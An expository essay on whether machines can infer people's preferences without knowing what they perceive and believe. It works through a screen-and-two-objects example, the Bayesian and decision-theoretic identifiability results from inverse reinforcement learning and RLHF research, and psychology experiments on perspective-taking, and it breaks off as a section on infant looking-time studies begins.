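# Can machines infer what people perceive, and does inferring their values depend on it?

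## What people want, what they believe and what they can see

Preference inference, or value inference, means using someone's choices, actions or ratings to work out what they want. Economists infer preferences from purchases, streaming services from clicks, and AI developers from people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. What people do depends on what they have seen and what they believe, as well as on what they want, but the observer usually has a record only of what they did.

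Consider a woman at a table with two objects on it. Object A lies in the open. Object B stands behind a small screen, which hides it from her but not from someone watching from the far side. She reaches out and takes A. She does it again, and keeps doing it, ten times in a row. An observer who forgets the screen sees her pass over B ten times and concludes that she prefers A. An observer who remembers the screen concludes much less, because she may have no idea that B is there. (Psychologists have run experiments with screens of this kind, with infants as the observers.)

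The woman is the chooser, and the observer is the person or machine interpreting her behaviour. She prefers A to B if she would rather have A when she knows she could have either. Her perceptual access is what she can see, hear or otherwise sense. The forgetful observer is mistaken about her perceptual access and so makes an unfounded claim about her preference.

### From seeing to acting

Perceptual access is fairly easy to compute. Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024), in *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?*, describe it as a line-of-sight calculation that takes the positions of the person and the object, the direction the person faces and any barriers in between, and gives a yes or a no. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) divides the process of forming beliefs about the world into perceptual access, which gives a person only part of what is there, and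 reasoning, which turns that part into beliefs. People can therefore be ignorant or mistaken. The woman is ignorant of B if she has never thought about the space behind the screen, but she has a false belief if she once looked there, found nothing, and someone put B down later.

Beliefs lead to action only when combined with desires. For example, someone goes to a café for a drink only if they are thirsty and believe it is open.

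Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, use the example of a hungry student to show how people infer what someone sees, believes and wants. The student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck in the near parking spot. A building blocks his view of the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, finds a Lebanese truck, and turns back to the Korean one. People who watch an animation of this judge that he likes Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck appears in it. He passed the Korean truck, so he was hoping for something better. He turned back as soon as he saw the Lebanese truck, so that wasn't what he hoped for. Presumably he believed the Mexican truck was round the corner.

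The observer has to run the chain backwards, from the action to everything that might have caused it. Baker and colleagues write the calculation for a single action as

$$\Pr(B,D,P,S\mid A)\;\propto\;\Pr(A\mid B_1,D)\times\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)\times\Pr(P\mid S)\times\Pr(B_0,D,S)$$

The left side is the probability of some combination of beliefs $B$, desires $D$, percepts $P$ and situation $S$, given that the observer saw action $A$. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The last factor on the right is how plausible the starting beliefs $B_0$, the desires and the situation were before the person did anything. $\Pr(P\mid S)$ is the chance that someone in that situation would see $P$. $\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)$ is the chance that seeing it would change their beliefs from $B_0$ to $B_1$, and $\Pr(A\mid B_1,D)$ is the chance that a person with those beliefs and desires would then do $A$. The observer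 who forgets the screen gets only $\Pr(P\mid S)$ wrong, but that leaves the conclusion about desires unsupported even if every later step is correct.

Inferring beliefs and desires from actions is hard because quite different combinations of them can lead to the same action. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people explained in their own words why a character had walked a certain way through a neighbourhood with two donut stores and a noodle shop. They did not know the character's tastes or whether the character's information was accurate, and they gave different explanations that all fit the walk. Some said the character didn't know that one donut store was open. Others said the character falsely believed that the noodle shop was open, or simply preferred the other donut store.

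The ambiguity shrinks a great deal if the observer already knows one of the unknowns. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers an observer who knows what an agent wants and tries to infer its beliefs. The agent picks one of two treatments and scores points for curing the patient. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and the experimenter sets that variable to 1 with probability $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rises, an agent that chooses optimally will switch from one treatment to the other at some threshold $\alpha^*$. The two treatments must have equal expected utility for the agent at that threshold, so the observer can set the two utilities equal and solve for the agent's own estimates of how well each treatment works. But someone trying to learn what a person values usually knows neither the person's values nor their beliefs.

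### Theory of mind and perspective-taking

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and perceptions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. The term comes from a 1978 paper by the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff. Its standard test is the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. An experimenter asks a child who has watched this where Sally will look for the marble. According to Leslie (1994), by about the age of four children attribute a false belief to Sally and predict that she will look in the basket.

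In the Sally-Anne task, the child already knows that Sally wants her marble, and predicts what Sally will do from that and from what Sally saw. Preference inference starts from the action and works out the desire, so a child or a machine could pass the Sally-Anne task and still misread the woman at the table. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, observes that most attempts to give machines a theory of mind have concentrated on learning preferences.

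Psychologists divide judgements about what others see into two levels. Level-1 perspective-taking is judging whether another person can see something, and level-2 is judging how it looks, or where it lies, from their position. *Direct and indirect measures of Level-2 perspective-taking in children and adults* (Surtees, Butterfill and Apperly, 2011) quotes the psychologist John Flavell and colleagues, who defined level 2 as understanding that an object in view of two people may "give rise to different visual impressions or experiences in the two". For example, when two people sit on opposite sides of a table, a numeral that looks like a 6 to one looks like a 9 to the other, and a cup on one person's right is on the other's left.

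Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?*, describe the experiments behind the distinction between level 1 and level 2 perspective-taking. Flavell's group showed three-year-olds a card with a dog on one side and a cat on the other and asked which animal the experimenter opposite could see. The children got this right. They did much worse when asked whether a picture of a turtle looked upright or upside down to the experimenter. *Autistic Adults Show Similar Performance and Sensitivity to Social Cues* says level 1 develops at 18 to 24 months and level 2 at four to five years.

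A typical mistake at either level is the egocentric error, which means answering from one's own view when the question is about someone else's. For a machine given a photograph, its own view is the camera's. Ding and colleagues asked 163 four-year-olds to choose which of four pictures a photographer would get from a given position. Egocentric errors were most pronounced when the photographer stood directly opposite the child and the objects were plain geometric solids.

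The screen case needs only level 1, but level 2 can matter for preferences too. Woo and colleagues give the example of two friends at a restaurant with one menu lying flat between them, upright for one and upside down for the other. Both can see the menu, but only one can read it. If the friend who sees it upside down orders the one dish she can make out, her companion learns little about her tastes.

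### The choice formula and two methods that use it

A machine that infers preferences needs some rule that links wants to choices. Economics supplies the idea of revealed preference, which is that what people choose shows what they prefer. People are not perfectly consistent, however, so AI researchers usually add some randomness. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, the most common version is noisily rational choice, or Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. Written out in full:

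$$P(c)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c')]\right)}$$

Here $c$ is an option and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of available options. $U(c)$ is the option's utility, a number for how much the chooser values its outcome, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. The function $\exp$ turns these values into positive numbers that grow quickly as the values grow. Dividing by the sum over every option $c'$ in the set makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently the chooser picks the better option. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity the chooser always takes the best option. If two options' utilities differ by 1, the chooser takes the better one 73% of the time when $\beta=1$ and 95% of the time when $\beta=3$.

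Perception enters this formula in two places. The average $\mathbb{E}$ should reflect the chooser's beliefs, not the observer's. Someone who carries an umbrella on a day that stays dry may have chosen well given the forecast they had. $\mathcal{C}$ should contain the options the chooser was choosing among. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that this set is explicit when a person compares two things presented to them. When a person just acts, the observer has to guess the set, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong conclusion about what the person values. In the screen case, the woman's set contains only A, while the forgetful observer's contains A and B.

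I would not expect $\beta$ to help with either mistake.

The formula describes random slips, but a woman who cannot see B takes A every time, which under the formula looks like a strong and steady preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a related point about people who are still finding out what they like. Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning, so the paper replaces the true reward in the exponent with the person's current estimate of it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying $\beta$ from one judgement to the next, with lower values for less reliable feedback. That could reduce the weight of a judgement by someone who saw too little, but the observer would still need to know which judgements to give less weight.

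Inverse reinforcement learning is one of the two main methods that rely on this kind of rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and trains a system to collect as much reward as possible. The inverse method starts from an agent's observed actions and computes a reward function that would explain them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

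Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind most chatbots, has three stages, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. People then compare several of the model's answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. For a pair of answers, the choice formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. Direct preference optimization, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers, is one of the newer methods that skip the separate reward model but still learn from people's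 comparisons.

### Three questions and a disagreement

It is easy to run together three questions about machines and the screen.

Tests of perspective-taking measure whether a machine can tell what a person sees. Given a picture of the table, the machine should answer that the woman cannot see B.

The machine may not use that fact when it interprets her behaviour. It might answer correctly about the screen and, a moment later, report that she prefers A. Humans, at least, do not always take another's perspective unprompted, even when they are able to. Surtees and colleagues showed 80 children and 20 adults a cartoon figure standing across a table from a numeral. The participants could judge whether the figure saw a 6 or a 9, but when they had only to report their own view, the figure's conflicting view did not interfere with their answers. Earlier experiments on level 1 had found such interference,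 with adults slower to report how many dots they saw when a figure in the room saw a different number.

A system can sometimes infer a person's preferences correctly without working out what they see or believe. If it ignores the screen, it may still be right about which object the woman prefers, either because she would take A even with both objects in view or because it has other evidence about her. So a model's poor score on perspective-taking does not prove that it gets preferences wrong. A proof that beliefs matter in principle also does not establish how often real systems go wrong by neglecting them.

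There are two opposed positions on this last question. One is that choices reveal nothing about what people want unless we also know what they believe. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans give some of the best examples for this position, though they consider inverse reinforcement learning promising. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the machine assumes they knew this, it will infer that they wanted a walk and not a drink. Someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. A wrong inference may do no harm as long as the machine only predicts more of the same behaviour. It matters when the machine applies the inferred preference in a new situation, for instance by suggesting a walk to a thirsty person when the café is open.

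The opposite position is that context, direct questions or ample data make a model of perception unnecessary. Steinhardt and Evans partly agree, saying that in a narrow task, such as picking one's favourite photos from a display, it is reasonable to treat people as knowing everything relevant. An observer can also put both objects in front of the woman and ask. In a large dataset, people move around, screens come down, and many of the thousands of choosers will have had a clear view of B. Perhaps simple associations would then be enough, such as "you want something because you reach for it", which is Baker and colleagues' summary of an approach they reject. Steinhardt and Evans recall a precedent from language modelling, where models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical trees, despite what linguistic theory would suggest.

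They reply that predicting behaviour is not the same as finding the values behind it. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. How much more data helps therefore depends on what the data contain. An observer would learn nothing new about whether the woman prefers A to B from ten thousand more trials with the screen in place, but could learn a good deal from a few trials without it.

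## Mathematical results on inferring preferences without knowing beliefs

### The screen case in numbers

Suppose the observer has no idea at first which object the woman prefers, and so gives a probability of 0.5 that she prefers A. If she sees both objects, she takes her preferred one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If she sees only A, she always takes A. She takes A five times in a row.

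The forgetful observer assumes that she saw both objects every time. If she prefers A, the chance of five As is $0.9^5=0.59049$. If she prefers B, it is $0.1^5=0.00001$. The two prior probabilities are equal and cancel, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prefers A}\mid\text{five As})=\frac{0.59049}{0.59049+0.00001}\approx 0.99998$$

A more careful observer gives even odds that the screen hid B throughout, whatever the woman's tastes. If B was out of sight, five As were certain. The chance of five As is therefore an average of the two possibilities:

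$$\text{if she prefers A: }\;0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.59049=0.795245$$

$$\text{if she prefers B: }\;0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.00001=0.500005$$

$$P(\text{prefers A}\mid\text{five As})=\frac{0.795245}{0.795245+0.500005}\approx 0.614$$

So the forgetful observer is 99.998% sure that she prefers A, and the careful one is about 61% sure.

The careful observer's confidence that the woman prefers A peaks at 64% after two choices, then falls to 57% after ten and 53% after twenty, and approaches 50% as the run continues. A woman who sees both objects sometimes takes the wrong one, so a long unbroken run of As is evidence that she can't see B. If she can't see B, her choices are no evidence of whether she likes it. After twenty As, the careful observer is 94% sure that the screen was there. If she never took the wrong object, confidence that she prefers A would stay at two thirds however long the run.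 If someone removes the screen after the first five choices and she takes A once more, that confidence rises from 61% to 93%.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe the same mistake in a supermarket. A shopper notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, because it has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packs infers a taste for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations on small grids, the researchers gave robots wrong ideas about what a person could have chosen and measured how much worse the robots then acted. The median loss was zero, because the robot often took the same route despite its mistaken belief, but in the worst cases it came to believe the opposite of the truth. They also proved that such errors cancel on average if the person would pick the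 same option from either set and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. An observer who can see behind the screen doesn't meet the second condition, because this observer errs only by crediting the woman with too many options.

### Trading belief against utility

In the screen case the observer knew everything about the woman except her tastes and her view. Usually the observer must also work out how likely she thinks various things are, and here choices run into a limit that decision theorists have known about for decades. A person who maximises expected utility ranks each option $a$ by

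$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The sum runs over states $s$, which are the ways the world might be. $p(s)$ is how likely the person thinks each state is, and $u(a,s)$ is how much they value what the option brings in that state. Now pick any positive number $k(s)$ for each state. Multiply the utilities in that state by $k(s)$ and divide the belief by it. The new beliefs no longer add up to one, so divide them all by their total, $Z=\sum_s p(s)/k(s)$. The new expected utility is

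$$\sum_s \frac{p(s)}{k(s)\,Z}\;k(s)\,u(a,s)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Every option's score has changed by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. If choices are noisy, the observer can absorb $Z$ into the consistency parameter $\beta$ and get identical choice probabilities. Even an observer who had watched this person make every possible choice would not know which beliefs and utilities were the real ones.

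*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the example of a wife whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs \$10,000 and pays \$100,000 if he stays paralysed. If she buys it, she loses \$10,000 if he recovers and gains \$90,000 if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers, the same indifference implies a 75% chance, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50%. Her indifference is therefore not enough to determine either her beliefs or what money is worth to her in each case.

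Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. They usually respond by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which singles out one set of beliefs. Leonard Savage, who built the classic theory of subjective probability on that assumption, admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that people's choices alone therefore don't determine the unique probabilities in Savage's theory.

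The assumption is reasonable for two objects on a table, because whether the woman enjoys having A hardly depends on what is behind the screen. It is much less safe where people care about the state itself, as with illness or elections. In *Do bets reveal beliefs*, Baccelli (2015) imagines asking a political expert who will win an election and judging the answer by how the expert bets. The expert is sure that a certain candidate will win, but thinks the result would be such a disaster that no winnings could matter afterwards. Anyone who inferred a forecast from the expert's bets would then be misled.

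### When the chooser may also be irrational

So far the chooser has tried to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming this. They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer knows the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what they would do in every situation, and looks for a planner and reward function with $p(R)=\pi$.

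Every reward function $R$ is compatible with the policy $\pi$, because there is always a planner that ignores $R$ and produces $\pi$. The woman who keeps taking A may want A. Or she may want B but always do whatever serves her wants worst, or she may want nothing and take A automatically.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out explanations that seem far-fetched, such as the perverse woman and the clockwork woman. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a description of the thing. Any planner and reward that fit will produce the policy in one short extra step, running the planner on the reward, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The clockwork explanation is little more than the policy with a reward of zero attached, so it is about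 as simple as an explanation can be. The same is true of a planner that chooses whatever gives the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.

An explanation that reverses a person's preferences is also simple. It adds one minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer than the one for the true explanation. A preference for simple explanations therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

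Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the account of a person that most of us would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain many facts about human bias. One such fact is why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result also requires a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations like flipping a sign are short.

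This matters for perception because even exact knowledge of what the woman can see would not rule out the perverse explanation. An observer also needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to actions, and can't get it from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They note that people often agree about one another's motives, which suggests that humans already share some of these assumptions. I take the theorem as a reason to state one's assumptions about the chooser, since every practical method starts with some.

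### How far errors in the model spread

Any such assumption will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a small error affects the inferred preferences. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that methods relying on behaviour alone can be very brittle when their model of the person is wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one result that supports this worry and another that limits it.

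In their set-up, the observer picks the reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make the recorded actions most likely under an assumed model of the person, $\tilde\pi$. The person's true behaviour follows $\pi^*$, with reward parameters $\theta^*$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures the gap between the two models. It is zero when they give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different.

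When actions lie on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal, even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the maximum possible. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by changing the behaviour only at the recorded actions. In their example, someone with one extreme preference is a billion times likelier than the model predicts to act within a tiny interval around the recorded action. The interval can be so narrow that actual and predicted behaviour hardly differ overall, but the inference uses only the recorded action, which falls inside it. They consider this construction too contrived to be likely in practice.

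The good news needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the likelihood of the data must have a single definite peak as the reward parameters vary. An action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises must not become attractive again as it rises further. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

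where $c$ measures how sharp the peak is, and the average on the right is over the situations the person gets into. Halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results when a person is wrong about what their actions will do. It is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\gamma$ is how much the person values a reward one step later relative to one now. $\Delta_P$ is the largest gap between the person's probabilities for what happens next and those in the observer's model. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the factor multiplying $\Delta_P$ is 800. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 80,000, so the guarantee is weak for people who give future rewards nearly as much weight as immediate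 ones.

The experiments came out better than these factors suggest. Simulated players crossed a grid where 30% of moves went astray, and underestimated how often that happened. Others steered a lunar lander while misjudging how strongly its engines would push. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew only gradually as the error in the observer's model of the player increased. The team also recorded ten people playing the lander game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The inferred reward got steadily better as the observer's model moved from near-perfect play towards the imitated human play. However, the unknown reward in these tests was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. People's real preferences have many more dimensions, so there are more ways to infer them wrongly.

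The positive result doesn't cover the woman at the table. She takes A however much she would like B, so her behaviour doesn't change with her preference and the likelihood has no peak. This also violates a separate assumption of the proof, that the right model of the person would identify the reward. If she falsely believes that there is nothing behind the screen, her error about what would happen if she reached there is 2, the largest value $\Delta_P$ can take.

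### Separating goals from expectations

Developers often train AI systems on people's comparisons of short clips instead of on people's actions. For example, someone watches two clips of a robot and says which is better. The answer depends on what the robot did and on what the viewer expects to happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) found conditions under which an observer can separate the viewer's preferences from these expectations, even if the expectations are wrong.

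In their example, a viewer compares two clips of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. In one clip, the robot takes a single step left, to the edge. In the other, it takes two steps right, towards the treasure. Most people would prefer the second clip. But a viewer who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer the first.

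The most common model of such choices scores a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards in it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action taken there. If every step has a reward of −1, the left clip scores −1 and the right clip scores −2. The model predicts that everyone favours the left clip, whatever they believe about the grid.

Another model, cumulative advantage, scores each step by $Q_*(s_t,a_t)-V_*(s_t)$, the value of the action taken minus the value of acting optimally from that state. This score depends on beliefs, but the observer has to assume that the viewer's beliefs are correct. Suppose the edge is a wall, but the viewer thinks the grid wraps around, and picks the left clip. An observer who knows about the wall, and thinks the viewer does too, will conclude that the viewer wants the robot on the left.

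Marklund and Van Roy use the bootstrapped return, which adds the viewer's own estimate $V$ of everything that will follow the clip:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

Suppose the robot is on the second of six squares in a row, and a treasure worth 10 is on the sixth. A viewer who knows about the wall expects five more steps from the left edge, so the left clip scores $-1+(10-5)=4$. The right clip ends two steps from the treasure and scores $-2+(10-2)=6$. A viewer who believes in wrapping expects to reach the treasure in one step from the left edge, so for this viewer the left clip scores $-1+(10-1)=8$. The first viewer therefore chooses the right clip and the second chooses the left, although both have the same $r$.

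The observer can separate $r$ from $V$ because the score counts rewards at every step but $V$ only at the end. If two clips end in the same square, $V$ cancels and only the rewards can explain the choice between them.

Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete, never-ending futures and gambles between them. The second is that the person imagines how things will continue after each clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. What they imagine may be false, but they must imagine that the clip has no permanent effect on how often each state occurs. Given both axioms, some pair $(r,V)$ accounts for all the person's preferences between clips, and in any such pair $r$ correctly ranks the complete futures. The proof works because the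 person imagines the same long-run average reward after every clip, so mistaken expectations shift the recovered reward by the same constant everywhere, which doesn't change the ranking.

They also worked out what happens if the observer fits one model to a person who follows another. The table shows whether unlimited data of the right kind would reveal what the person wants. In the middle row, the observer knows how the environment really works.

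| What the person's choices follow | Observer fits partial return | Observer fits cumulative advantage | Observer fits bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, two artificial viewers wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the same reward function from both, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning was slower when expectations weighed more heavily in the viewers' choices, and faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same place.

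Ignoring people's expectations can lead a machine to misjudge their values even when those expectations are accurate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that mistakes the means for the end will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. In the formal version, an agent must pass through an unpleasant middle state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward. From the goal it returns to a neutral state, where it waits a long time for another chance. People rate the middle state highly because it leads to the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that if partial return is fitted to comparisons of single steps, the agent learns each state's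 value instead of its reward. The trained agent then stays in the middle state forever and earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

The Alignment Theorem covers a viewer who misjudges the future, but not one who failed to see part of the clip. In the model, the viewer can be wrong only about $V$, which concerns what comes after the last state. The rewards in the sum are for states that the viewer is assumed to have seen. Suppose the grid has a pit that the viewer can't see. The viewer will be indifferent between a clip in which the robot falls in and climbs out and an equally long clip in which it walks around the pit, as long as both end on the same square. The observer, who has the full record, will infer that falling into pits does not reduce the reward. Marklund and Van Roy state that they do not deal with partial observability. Other researchers have proved separate theorems about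 raters with limited views.

### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that preferences can be easier to infer when people decide under uncertainty. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, so an observer learns nothing from that decision about how someone weighs freedom against public health. People will disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test, so an observer can learn from their decisions how they weigh the two.

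Their main example is a doctor who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $q$ be the probability, given the evidence, that the patient is having one. Treating someone who is well incurs a loss of $c$, and failing to treat someone who is ill incurs a loss of $1-c$, so $c$ captures the doctor's preferences. The expected loss is $c(1-q)$ from treating and $(1-c)q$ from not treating, so treating is at least as good when $q\ge c$. If the doctor treats patients when $q=0.22$ and sends them home when $q=0.18$, then $c$ lies between 0.18 and 0.22.

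The observer needs cases near the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell show that

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions are enough to find $c$ to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $p_c$ is roughly how densely cases fall around the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $p_c=1$, and 74 decisions give $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If every case is clear-cut, no amount of data is enough. For any method there are then doctors whose $c$ it will miss by $\epsilon$ or more at least half the time.

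The assumptions are strong. Both the observer and the doctor know the true probabilities, the doctor minimises expected cost, and each decision is a single yes or no. The doctor's uncertainty helps the observer because the observer knows exactly how uncertain the doctor is. Without that knowledge, different combinations of belief and utility can again explain the same decision. A doctor who treats when the risk is 20% may be especially afraid of missing a heart attack, or may think the risk is 40%.

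Laidlaw and Russell do relax the assumption that the doctor uses all the evidence. A busy doctor might go by blood pressure and heart rate and never look at the heart trace. If the observer knows which evidence the doctor ignores, the formula for the number of decisions needed stays the same, with $q$ recalculated for the evidence the doctor uses. If the observer doesn't know, they can still find $c$, but the number of decisions needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$. They also need a condition that excludes cases where the doctor's decisions happen to match those of a colleague with different information and different priorities. This result is closer to the screen example than the other positive results are, because the observer learns from the pattern of decisions what the doctor took into account.

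### When ignorance of beliefs does no harm

Inferring preferences is simplest when the chooser's beliefs are correct, because the observer then needs to know only the facts. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices usually assume this. These economists also assume that the chooser sees things they don't, and use these to explain why behaviour looks partly random. At the table, by contrast, the observer sees more than the woman. Correct beliefs are most plausible in familiar surroundings. Rawat and Rust report that Google used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to estimate which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Many of those travellers presumably knew the roads.

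Not knowing a person's beliefs is also harmless if the beliefs cancel out of the comparison, as they do for two fully visible clips that end in the same place. Alternatively, the observer can measure the beliefs separately. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes earlier work in which people performed tasks with known rewards, so that researchers could estimate their beliefs and use those estimates in other tasks. This helps only if people hold the same beliefs across tasks. The programs that infer beliefs and preferences together lack this calibration and rely on other assumptions.

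Tsakas suggests a different measurement, which works even if utility depends on the state. Suppose the paralysed husband has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug, and his wife doesn't know whether he got it. Once it is settled whether he recovers, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so her bets on the treatment reveal her beliefs about it. Suppose those bets imply a 60% chance that he got the drug if he recovers and a 30% chance if he doesn't. Her overall probability $x$ of recovery must satisfy $0.6x+0.3(1-x)=0.5$, which gives $x=2/3$. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery without the drug is $0.4\times\tfrac{2}{3}\div 0.5$, or about 53%. With that probability, the insurance example implies that a dollar is worth nearly eight times as much to her if he recovers. The method still needs an assumption about her preferences, that she doesn't care about the treatment itself,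 but this is easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not he recovers.

An observer can also vary what people know. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proved that an observer can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from choices made under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other. One level is enough if the observer knows how the information relates to the facts. The method requires data on how often people choose each option, so it needs many repetitions and, as Tsakas points out, doesn't suit one-off events.

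The screen case shows why it matters whether the observer knows how the woman's information varies. Suppose the screen now goes up or comes down at random before each choice, with equal chances, and the observer knows this but never learns which trials had the screen. The woman takes A with probability 0.95 on each trial if she prefers A and 0.55 if she prefers B. After five As in a row the observer is 94% sure that she prefers A, and after twenty it is 99.998% sure, this time with good reason. But suppose the observer doesn't know how often the screen is up, and finds over thousands of trials that she takes A 95% of the time. She may prefer A and see B on half the trials, or prefer B and see it on only one trial in eighteen. Both explanations predict the same frequency, so more trials of the same kind can't show which is true.

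## Experiments on how infants and adults judge what others want

Psychologists have tested whether people draw the conclusions about the woman at the table that the mathematics supports. They stage the screen case with an actor as the chooser, change only what the actor can see or know, and check whether the observer attributes a preference to her. Most of the observers have been infants, because the psychologists wanted to know how early in life people take a chooser's perspective into account.

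### Measuring expectations by looking time

An infant can't say which object an actor prefers, so experimenters time how long the infant looks. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016), in *Psychological reasoning in infancy*, describe the usual technique, the violation-of-expectation method. It relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events that conflict with what they expect. The experimenter shows the infant one event several times and then two different events. If infants look reliably longer at one, the experimenter concludes that it surprised them.

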